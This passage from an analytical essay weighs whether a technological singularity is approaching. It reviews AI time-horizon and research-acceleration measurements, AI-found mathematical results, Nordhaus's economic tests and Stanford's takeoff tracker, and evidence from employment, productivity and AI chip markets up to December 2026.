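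The other reanalysis suggests that doublings of the time horizon do not all reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily after that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the horizon's rapid growth in past years, but it cannot explain why the horizon has kept growing now that the best models are far beyond 30 minutes.

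In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR had models design new tests of AI, which is part of its researchers' job, its staff found none of the tests useful.

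### Real work is messier

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compared the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length forecasters derive from METR's trend. The forecasters' figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and he finds that the gap is growing.

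A rough calculation from OpenAI's two bands of tasks partly supports him. If success falls with task length along METR's curve, and the typical task is near the middle of its band, agents at OpenAI had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far shorter than METR's, but they doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate. At 80% success, the same calculation gives roughly 15 minutes in both months, though this extends the curve well beyond the data. Agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing a long task, but not much more dependable on short ones.

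The two measures also differ in what counts as success. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can usually check the result. A task at OpenAI may depend on unwritten knowledge of a project, and it counts as unaided only if no human helps. OpenAI's internal figures are therefore a better guide to how much work AI can take over today, while METR's are easier to compare from year to year.

In November, Epoch AI published a stricter test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

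Fable's average of 82% with no passes suggests that it did much of the work but left something for a person to fix. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That weakness matters most for an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers that cannot tell good work from bad would waste computing power on poor experiments. However, the tasks all came from one organisation, and a model that falls just short of the standard may still save its staff a lot of time.

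### New mathematics

AI can do more than routine tasks and is now solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. It held that if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check, but that nobody was likely to have found it by brute force.

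In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November, that settles how much work it takes to multiply two very large square matrices (tables of numbers). The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to end at 2. The true value is exactly 2.25, so doubling the number of rows in very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again themselves. The November paper proves that no method can have a lower exponent and states the result in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify.

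These results are strong evidence that AI can have important new ideas, but weaker evidence that it can run a research programme. People had stated both problems precisely long ago, and a computer or a careful reader can check the answers. Someone who studies AI often has to decide which question is worth asking, and then run an expensive experiment with ambiguous results to answer it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which tests models without outside tools. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

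AI research still benefits from this lopsided ability, because much of the work is programming. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster, and that they ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025. Its supply of chips also grew substantially over that period, so agents cannot account for all of the increase. Perhaps more telling, fewer people came this year to the office hours that teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

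### Has progress itself sped up?

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change.

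The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

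METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the added 0.9, and would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's mechanism.

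Anthropic's safety policy calls for a response when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, the company said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is a poor warning if the company that set it also decides whether a figure this close to 2 counts as crossing it.

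Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only the software part speeds up, it has to go about 2 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold.
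3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Her rough estimate is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits. But programmers have badly misjudged their own gains before, as METR's 2025 trial showed, and other figures are much lower. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. On Cotra's assumptions, that is a fair exchange if agents make people 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive. OpenAI is a different company, and its researchers may have compared the best agents with slightly worse ones instead of none, but the gap between 1.7 and 10 is hard to explain by these differences alone. AI may have raised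 the pace at Anthropic by less than METR's central estimate, or researchers may need less extra labour than Cotra's model implies, perhaps because agents also help them get more out of each experiment.

There is strong evidence that AI does more research tasks, good evidence that laboratories get more research done, and moderate evidence that progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic and on tasks with clear answers. An explosion also requires earlier progress to keep speeding up later progress. Cotra notes that extrapolating the present acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

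A single year's figure cannot show whether the pace of progress is still rising. Suppose a company makes two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Its pace may have doubled at the start of the year and stayed there, or it may have climbed steadily from the old rate in January to three times that rate in December. Halfway through the year, the two paths differ by only a quarter of a year's progress, and by the end they have reached the same total. In the following year, the company whose pace doubled once would make two more years' worth of progress, while the one whose pace kept climbing at the same rate would make four. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

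## What do economic statistics show?

American economic statistics do not show that a singularity is under way. Productivity is growing only slightly faster than its average since 1947, and the clearest signs of an approaching economic singularity were already rising before the first large language models. Nordhaus designed tests for an economic singularity in the 2010s, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has repeated some of them this year. Both sets of tests are based on a theory of how cheap computing could make an economy grow ever faster.

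### When cheap information speeds up growth

Nordhaus uses a standard growth model in which an economy makes one product from two inputs. Labour, L, stands for everything scarce that grows slowly or not at all. Information capital, K, stands for computers, software and similar equipment, and technology multiplies its usefulness by a factor A. The inputs combine in a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

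Y = [a·(A·K)^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, and a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the capital term and output can both grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the capital term shrinks towards zero as effective capital (A·K) grows, and output approaches a ceiling that depends only on labour.

The table shows output when labour stays at 1 and a is 0.3. Brackets show capital's share of income.

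| Effective capital | Output, σ = 0.8 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (30%) | 1 (30%) | 1 (30%) |
| 100 | 2.5 (12%) | 4.0 (30%) | 6.5 (52%) |
| 10,000 | 3.5 (4%) | 15.8 (30%) | 117 (73%) |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 (1%) | 63 (30%) | 4,829 (87%) |

With an elasticity of 0.8, no amount of computing could raise output above 4.2 times its starting level. If the elasticity is 1.25, a millionfold increase in effective capital raises output almost five-thousandfold.

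An economic singularity also requires growth to accelerate. With labour fixed, output grows at the rate α(h + k), where α is capital's share of income, h is the growth rate of A and k is the growth rate of the capital stock. When σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 as effective capital accumulates. k also rises, because people reinvest part of an output that is growing faster. Growth therefore accelerates even if h is constant.

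### Eighty years in the model

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. The table below shows the results of repeating the simulation with assumed starting values: a capital share of 30%, a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% a year and a capital stock worth 2.15 years of output. The growth rates are instantaneous.

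| Year | Capital share | Output growth | Wage growth | Capital ÷ annual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 2.15 |
| 20 | 44% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1.87 |
| 40 | 61% | 12% | 10% | 1.34 |
| 60 | 80% | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 80 | 97% | 80% | 64% | 0.26 |

Wages always grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output, or 80% of that rate in this run. Workers end up with a tiny share of income, but their pay rises faster than ever before. In Nordhaus's own run, wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80, so growth takes off somewhat sooner with his settings.

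In the first 20 years, the growth rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points, which an observer could mistake for a good run of years, while the capital share rises by 14 points. Someone looking for an economic singularity would therefore watch the make-up of the economy as well as its growth. In the 2021 version of the paper, Nordhaus wrote that his tests could give "early warning signs".

### Six tests and two dates

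Nordhaus applied six tests to American data and dated the singularity to the year when economic growth would pass 20%. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate around when the capital share passes 80%.

| Test | What the data showed | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | – |
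| Capital share is rising | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital–output ratio is rising ever faster | Falling since 1960, by 0.2% to 1.2% a year | Negative | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% to 6.4% between 1960 and 2012 | Positive | More than a century away |
| Official figures are hiding fast productivity growth | No general acceleration outside information technology, 1987–2014 | Negative | – |

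The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure. Nordhaus's estimates for the whole period were 1.08 and 1.12 when he assumed that technology had favoured neither input, but 0.66 and 0.75 when he allowed it to steadily favour one. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for a broad set of countries. Past statistics may also be a poor guide to machines that can do new things. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none, as with a drone, removes labour as a limit.

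He gets his date of 2100 by extending the capital share in a straight line at 0.47 percentage points a year. The trend has held so far. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. At 0.47 points a year, the remaining 47.3% would grow to 80% in about 2096. But a straight line assumes that the trend will not accelerate, which is the point in question. In the simulation above, an observer who extended the trend of the first ten years would expect the share to reach 80% in year 79, about two decades later than it does.

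The date for information capital is even less certain. Intellectual property and information-processing equipment together rose from 4.6% of private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. Their share will pass 80% in about 2150 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, but not until after 2600 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year.

Nordhaus's test for hidden growth contains an arithmetic error, at least in the 2017 draft. He put consumers' purchases of information technology at about 2.5% of GDP and supposed that statisticians were missing 10 percentage points of annual productivity growth in those products. He concluded that this would hide 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25. Missing a quarter of a point matters when total factor productivity is growing by 1% a year, but it is far too little to hide a singularity. Stanford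 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is roughly half a percent of GDP, and official output leaves most of it out.

Nordhaus also looked for a milder effect on the demand side. If people spent a growing share of their money on products whose prices were falling fast, average consumption growth would rise towards that of the fastest industries, though even a strong shift could not make growth unlimited. In 89 categories of American spending going back to 1929, spending tended to shift slightly away from such products, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

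In the 2021 version, Nordhaus reached the same conclusion as in the draft and called it tentative. The data and code that Nordhaus (2021) deposited for the article include a capital-stock spreadsheet last changed in 2014 and a productivity spreadsheet from 2019, so the tests describe the economy before ChatGPT.

### Is it the singularity that failed, or the model?

In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on the paper, Hanson pointed out that the data contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions. He added that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution below 1, which would rule out the mechanism. He seems to have read an earlier version of the paper with a different list of tests. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, includes falling capital prices and accelerating wages among the six tests, but not the elasticity or hidden growth.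 Wages failed that test because their growth had slowed. They would fail it again now, since real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Hanson said that this was far from the only possible model of a singularity, and he did not conclude that a singularity was impossible. He praised the model for setting a standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

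*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which output becomes infinite at a finite date because the economy accumulates data that help to automate work. The data bring diminishing returns but never wear out. The model doesn't need two of Nordhaus's main assumptions, that the productivity of capital grows at a rate fixed from outside and that capital and labour are good substitutes. If the model is right, an elasticity below 1 would not exclude a singularity, and Hanson's strongest objection would apply only to Nordhaus's version.

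The economists Jones and Tonetti also let automation feed back into the production of goods and ideas, but they fit their model to the historical record and find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly. The reason is "weak links". When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the slowest ones limit total output, even after fast-improving machines have taken over most of the others. The column for σ = 0.8 in the first table shows how severe this limit can be. *Complete* automation would remove it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models and find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate and lower labour's share of income. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will keep doing some essential tasks, which a century of data on partial automation cannot settle.

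### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its Takeoff Tracker this year to repeat Nordhaus's exercise with current data. It kept his tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and hidden productivity growth because no one publishes regular figures for it.

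It dropped the capital–output ratio because the ratio could move either way. In the simulation, capital per unit of output falls from 2.15 to 1.34 over the first 40 years because each machine produces more. But if statisticians count a machine as two when its productivity doubles, the ratio rises from 2.15 to about 73. Nordhaus meant the second measure and used quality-adjusted capital stocks, but an observer who is unsure how complete the adjustment is can't tell which direction to expect.

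The lab added measures of output, labour productivity, interest rates and energy, along with two "network-adjusted" capital shares, which count the income that goes to owners of capital at every stage of the supply chain. Suppose a server costs $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for the owners of its capital and spends $50 on chips. The chipmaker pays $10 of that $50 in wages and keeps $40 for its own owners. Capital receives $70 in all, so the network-adjusted share is 70%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any human labour.

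Grading a series takes four steps:

1. The lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows a high or low reading to persist for a while.
2. It simulates many artificial histories from that trend and refits the line to each, to allow for errors in the fit.
3. It simulates the years after 2019, centring the results on the trend's level in 2010.
4. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, one from the 80th percentile up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at the 95th or above as strong evidence. Everything else is neutral.

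In the June version of its tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two indicators strong, three mild, seven neutral and none contradictory, and saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". By the latest available reading, on 1 July, the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker and moved interest rates from neutral to mild.

| Indicator | Grade, July 2026 | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
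| Software and R&D as a share of fixed assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Information-processing share of equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but within the historical range |
| Electricity generation | Mild | Growth slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near average |
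| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near average |

If the 12 series were unrelated, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.6 strong grades, 1.8 mild ones and 2.4 contradictory ones. It would produce six or more mild or strong grades only about 2% of the time. The true probability is higher because the series are closely related: three of them measure software, research or computing equipment as a share of capital.

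The growth rates and the network-adjusted shares are all neutral. The shares would be among the most direct signs that machines were starting to reproduce themselves without labour. However, the tracker covers only the United States, and much of the world's chipmaking takes place in Taiwan and South Korea.

### When an old trend counts as strong evidence

Centring the simulations on 2010 greatly affects the grades. For example, a hypothetical indicator that rises steadily by 0.3 points a year from 1997 to 2026 ends 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points, the indicator is 2.4 standard deviations above the centre, at about the 99th percentile, and counts as strong evidence. If the lab had instead extended the trend to 2026, the same indicator would be at the 50th percentile and count as neutral.

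The lab deliberately chose a method that counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. One argument for this choice is that Nordhaus's simulation produces a long, smooth rise in the capital share. But the lab itself describes both of the indicators that count as strong as continuations of old trends. They would probably look much the same if generative AI did not exist, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. The capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus cites research that attributes a substantial part of the increase to housing or measurement error.

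The method also makes a change for the worse hard to see. If the invented indicator stopped rising tomorrow, it would remain 4.8 points above its 2010 level and would still count as strong evidence years later. It would have to fall by more than 6 points to count as contradictory. The test is harder to pass for a series that was falling before 2019. Information-processing equipment fell as a share of the equipment stock from 2000 to 2015 and had to recover before it could count as evidence at all, so its mild grade is arguably more informative than either of the strong ones.

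A reader can correct for much of this by checking whether a series has departed from its pre-2019 trend. According to the lab's descriptions, the software share and electricity generation may have, but the capital share has not.

### Interest rates as a sign

Most of the tracker's measures record what has already happened, but interest rates also reflect what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and will lend only at a high rate. In a common textbook formula, the real interest rate equals a constant for impatience plus a second constant, θ, times expected consumption growth. If θ is 1 and people raise their forecast of annual growth over the next decade from 2% to 5%, the ten-year real rate rises by three percentage points. An approaching singularity should also raise rates by making new capital more profitable.

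Nordhaus expected the opposite, writing in the 2017 draft that returns on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his own model, which fits the lab's reading better. In the simulation above, the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 9% to 40% over the first 40 years, because output per unit of capital and capital's share of output both rise.

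The evidence is the yield on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds. The grade rose to mild in July while the lab's description of the data stayed the same, so the yield has probably just crossed the 80th percentile. Government deficits and heavy borrowing to build data centres could explain this, since both raise real rates, whether or not the investment is profitable. A rise of several percentage points in long-term real rates, with no matching rise in deficits, would be much harder to explain without expectations of very fast growth.

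Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) observed in July that financial markets had responded strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs showed few signs of a broad transformation. They proposed watching whether that gap narrows. It could narrow because output and jobs start to change more or because markets fall, and AI share prices have since fallen sharply.

### Jobs

Vinge expected automation to reach increasingly high-level jobs and cause lasting unemployment. In Nordhaus's simulation, however, everyone ends up employed at soaring wages, so full employment would be only weak evidence against an economic singularity. Nordhaus also considered an economy with two kinds of worker, one of which machines can fully replace. That group's wages fall with the price of computing until its members stop working. He compares them to the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who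 could add several columns of figures at once in their heads, a skill no longer in demand once offices had adding machines.

The best evidence that AI has begun to do this concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends this work to April 2026 with a fixed sample of 25,000 American firms. The figures below are average annual changes in employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

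| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

For young workers in occupations exposed to AI, the employment loss adds up to about 12%. Employment fell among young software developers and customer service staff, while the number of young home health aides grew. Employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but not in those where they work through tasks with it. This difference makes AI a more likely cause.

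The effect on total employment is still tiny. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and 38% of the sample worked in the most exposed occupations. If young people were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 12% loss of their jobs in the most exposed occupations would be about a third of 1% of all jobs.

Other researchers dispute the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relation between exposure to AI and total employment. The lasting unemployment that Vinge had in mind would require workers to lose jobs in one occupation without finding them in another, but so far employment has grown even in the most exposed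 occupations.

According to Fortune (2026), the US economy added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, although output kept growing at a healthy pace. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of workers. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which slowed labour force growth.

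### How fast AI is spreading

Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster, and generative AI has spread quickly. In 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that about 40% of working-age Americans had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, as had the personal computer after three. By November 2025, according to The Nightly, 41% of American workers were using generative AI at work, up from 31% a year earlier.

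The comparison somewhat favors AI, because people had to buy an expensive machine to use a personal computer but could try ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. New technologies can spread through networks built for earlier ones, so faster adoption was likely whether or not a singularity was approaching.

AI use at work is also fairly common but mostly light. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that most firms use AI little or not at all. Some workplace surveys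 in the Stanford lab's collection show a recent fall in use. People who view AI as a normal technology expect this pattern of common but light use in the early years. A jump in daily use across most industries within a year or two would be better evidence of something unusual.

### Why productivity may lag

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up about eight years later. Electricity took even longer. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories gained most in the 1920s, after their owners had replaced central steam engines with separate motors and rearranged the machines.

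Firms that adopt AI first have to invest in things that statisticians do not count as output, such as new procedures and training, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) places it among the main economic accounts of AI. Suppose a firm produces 100 units in 100 hours, then moves 5 of those hours to redesigning its work. Measured output drops to 95 and productivity seems to fall by 5%, although nobody has become less efficient. If the redesign later raises output to 110, productivity seems to jump by almost 16% from its low point, but the true gain is 10%.

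Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the upturn has begun. According to Fortune, he estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade, and says the economy is moving from investment into a "harvest phase". His lab's tracker still lists productivity growth as neutral.

Official figures show good but not extraordinary US productivity growth in 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first estimate of the annualised rate, 3.6%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised to 4.9% on 8 December, the highest in six years. Such a large revision within five weeks shows that a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and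 2.2% since 1947. The growth rate would have to double three times to reach the 20% that Nordhaus used to date a singularity.

AI's contribution to productivity growth depends on how many people use it, for how much of their work, and how much it helps. If half of all workers used AI for a tenth of their hours, and it made those hours 30% more productive, output per hour would be 1.5% higher. Over three years, that would add half a percentage point a year, which is significant but easy to confuse with the effects of other causes. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect so far is small and that most of the pickup began before generative AI was widely used. The Nightly adds that tighter immigration policy and a sharp fall in temporary work have removed many lower-productivity jobs from the average.

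Long lags can reasonably explain weak figures, but they also make optimistic forecasts harder to test. Kurzweil expected much faster growth than the United States has had. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that growth passed 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, during a housing boom and the recovery from the pandemic, and Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that productivity was a puzzle for his thesis. The lag should also shrink if AI becomes able to do the reorganising itself, so someone who expects a singularity soon has less reason than most to expect a delay as long as electricity's.

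Nordhaus's mechanism also requires the economy to keep producing more capital at ever lower prices, and so far the AI boom has strained its capacity to do so. Carollo and colleagues report that data centres have driven up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. Productivity in American manufacturing fell at an annual rate of 0.5% in the third quarter, and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

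## What would show that the singularity is not arriving?

Several observations could show that a singularity is not close, or that current AI methods will not lead to one, though nothing we can observe today could show that one will never happen. None of these signs has clearly appeared as of December 2026. Rents for AI chips have begun to fall, electricity is scarce, and OpenAI has twice paused some of its training, but each of these can be explained without a slowdown in the technical trends.

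### Never, not soon, and not by this path

People who doubt that a singularity is coming may mean that it will never happen, or only that it will not happen within a stated period, such as ten years. They may also mean that current methods, chiefly the training of ever larger neural networks, will not produce it, even if other methods could.

The 2008 magazine issue that Zorpette and Horgan opened includes views from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the hand-held computer company Palm. Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. Brooks suggested that computation might be the wrong way to think about what brains do. That would count against reaching a singularity through computers, but not through, say, improving the brain with drugs. Hawkins said a singularity would "never" come,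 because exponential growth consumes exponentially growing resources, which always run out. But he also expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. Growth could continue until machines far exceed human ability before resources run out, so his argument rules out endless growth but not a technological singularity.

For each sign, the table gives a reading that would count as evidence that the singularity is not arriving. The thresholds are rough judgements, set far enough from current figures that one bad quarter could not produce such a reading.

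| Sign | Claim it would support | Reading that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Chip progress | Not soon | New chips improve computation per dollar by less than 10% a year for three years |
| Demand for chips | Not by this path | Total computation in use falls for a year while electricity and credit are plentiful |
| Financing | Not soon | Spending on AI chips and data centres falls for two years |
| Electric power | Not soon | Running computing power grows less than 1.5-fold a year while rents stay high |
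| Research productivity | Not by this path | AI progress slows for two years while research effort, including AI's share, keeps growing |
| Deliberate slowing | Not soon | All the leading developers stop training stronger models for more than a year |
| A ceiling on ability | Never | Many unrelated methods level off near the best human performance on most kinds of task |

The last reading is already out of reach for some tasks, since chess and Go programs are far better than any person.

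### Are customers losing interest in chips?

Vinge's chain of failures requires customers to lose interest in better hardware, but sales figures show no sign of that. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier, and has begun shipping its next-generation Vera Rubin systems. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion.

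Price-performance is harder to interpret. Over the long run, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computation each year, but it bought less during much of 2026 for people who rent chips. 龙 reports in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B200 chip rose from a low of $4.29 in January to $6.01 in October. A dollar therefore bought 29% less computation on the same chip, because demand had outrun supply and not because the technology had got worse. The speed and purchase price of successive chips are a better measure of technical progress than rents, which mostly reflect scarcity.

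Rents for AI chips began to fall in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the evidence, much of it from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SpaceX, which both uses and rents out chips, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX is offering them at 23% below the market rate. Rents for the newer B300 have fallen 24% since mid-October, according to an index of actual rental deals. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, describes a "sudden overhang of supply". *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, reports that, according to brokers, start-ups have been quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented.

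These could be early signs of Vinge's chain, but other explanations fit better so far. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which frees those chips for other customers. Buyers also expect a wave of better chips in 2027, so older ones should lose value. Even after the recent drop, B200 rents were 48% higher than in late August, although Anthropic's token prices had fallen 49%. Apparently, customers used so many more tokens when prices fell that chips stayed scarce.

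Rents normally fall when supply grows. If the number of chips in use rose by 50% and rents fell by 20%, customers would spend 20% more in total. Parekh quotes JPMorgan estimates that shipments of AI chips will rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Growth would slow from 61% to 43%, but shipments would still be far from levelling off.

Four different problems could make chip sales fall, and they would leave different traces.

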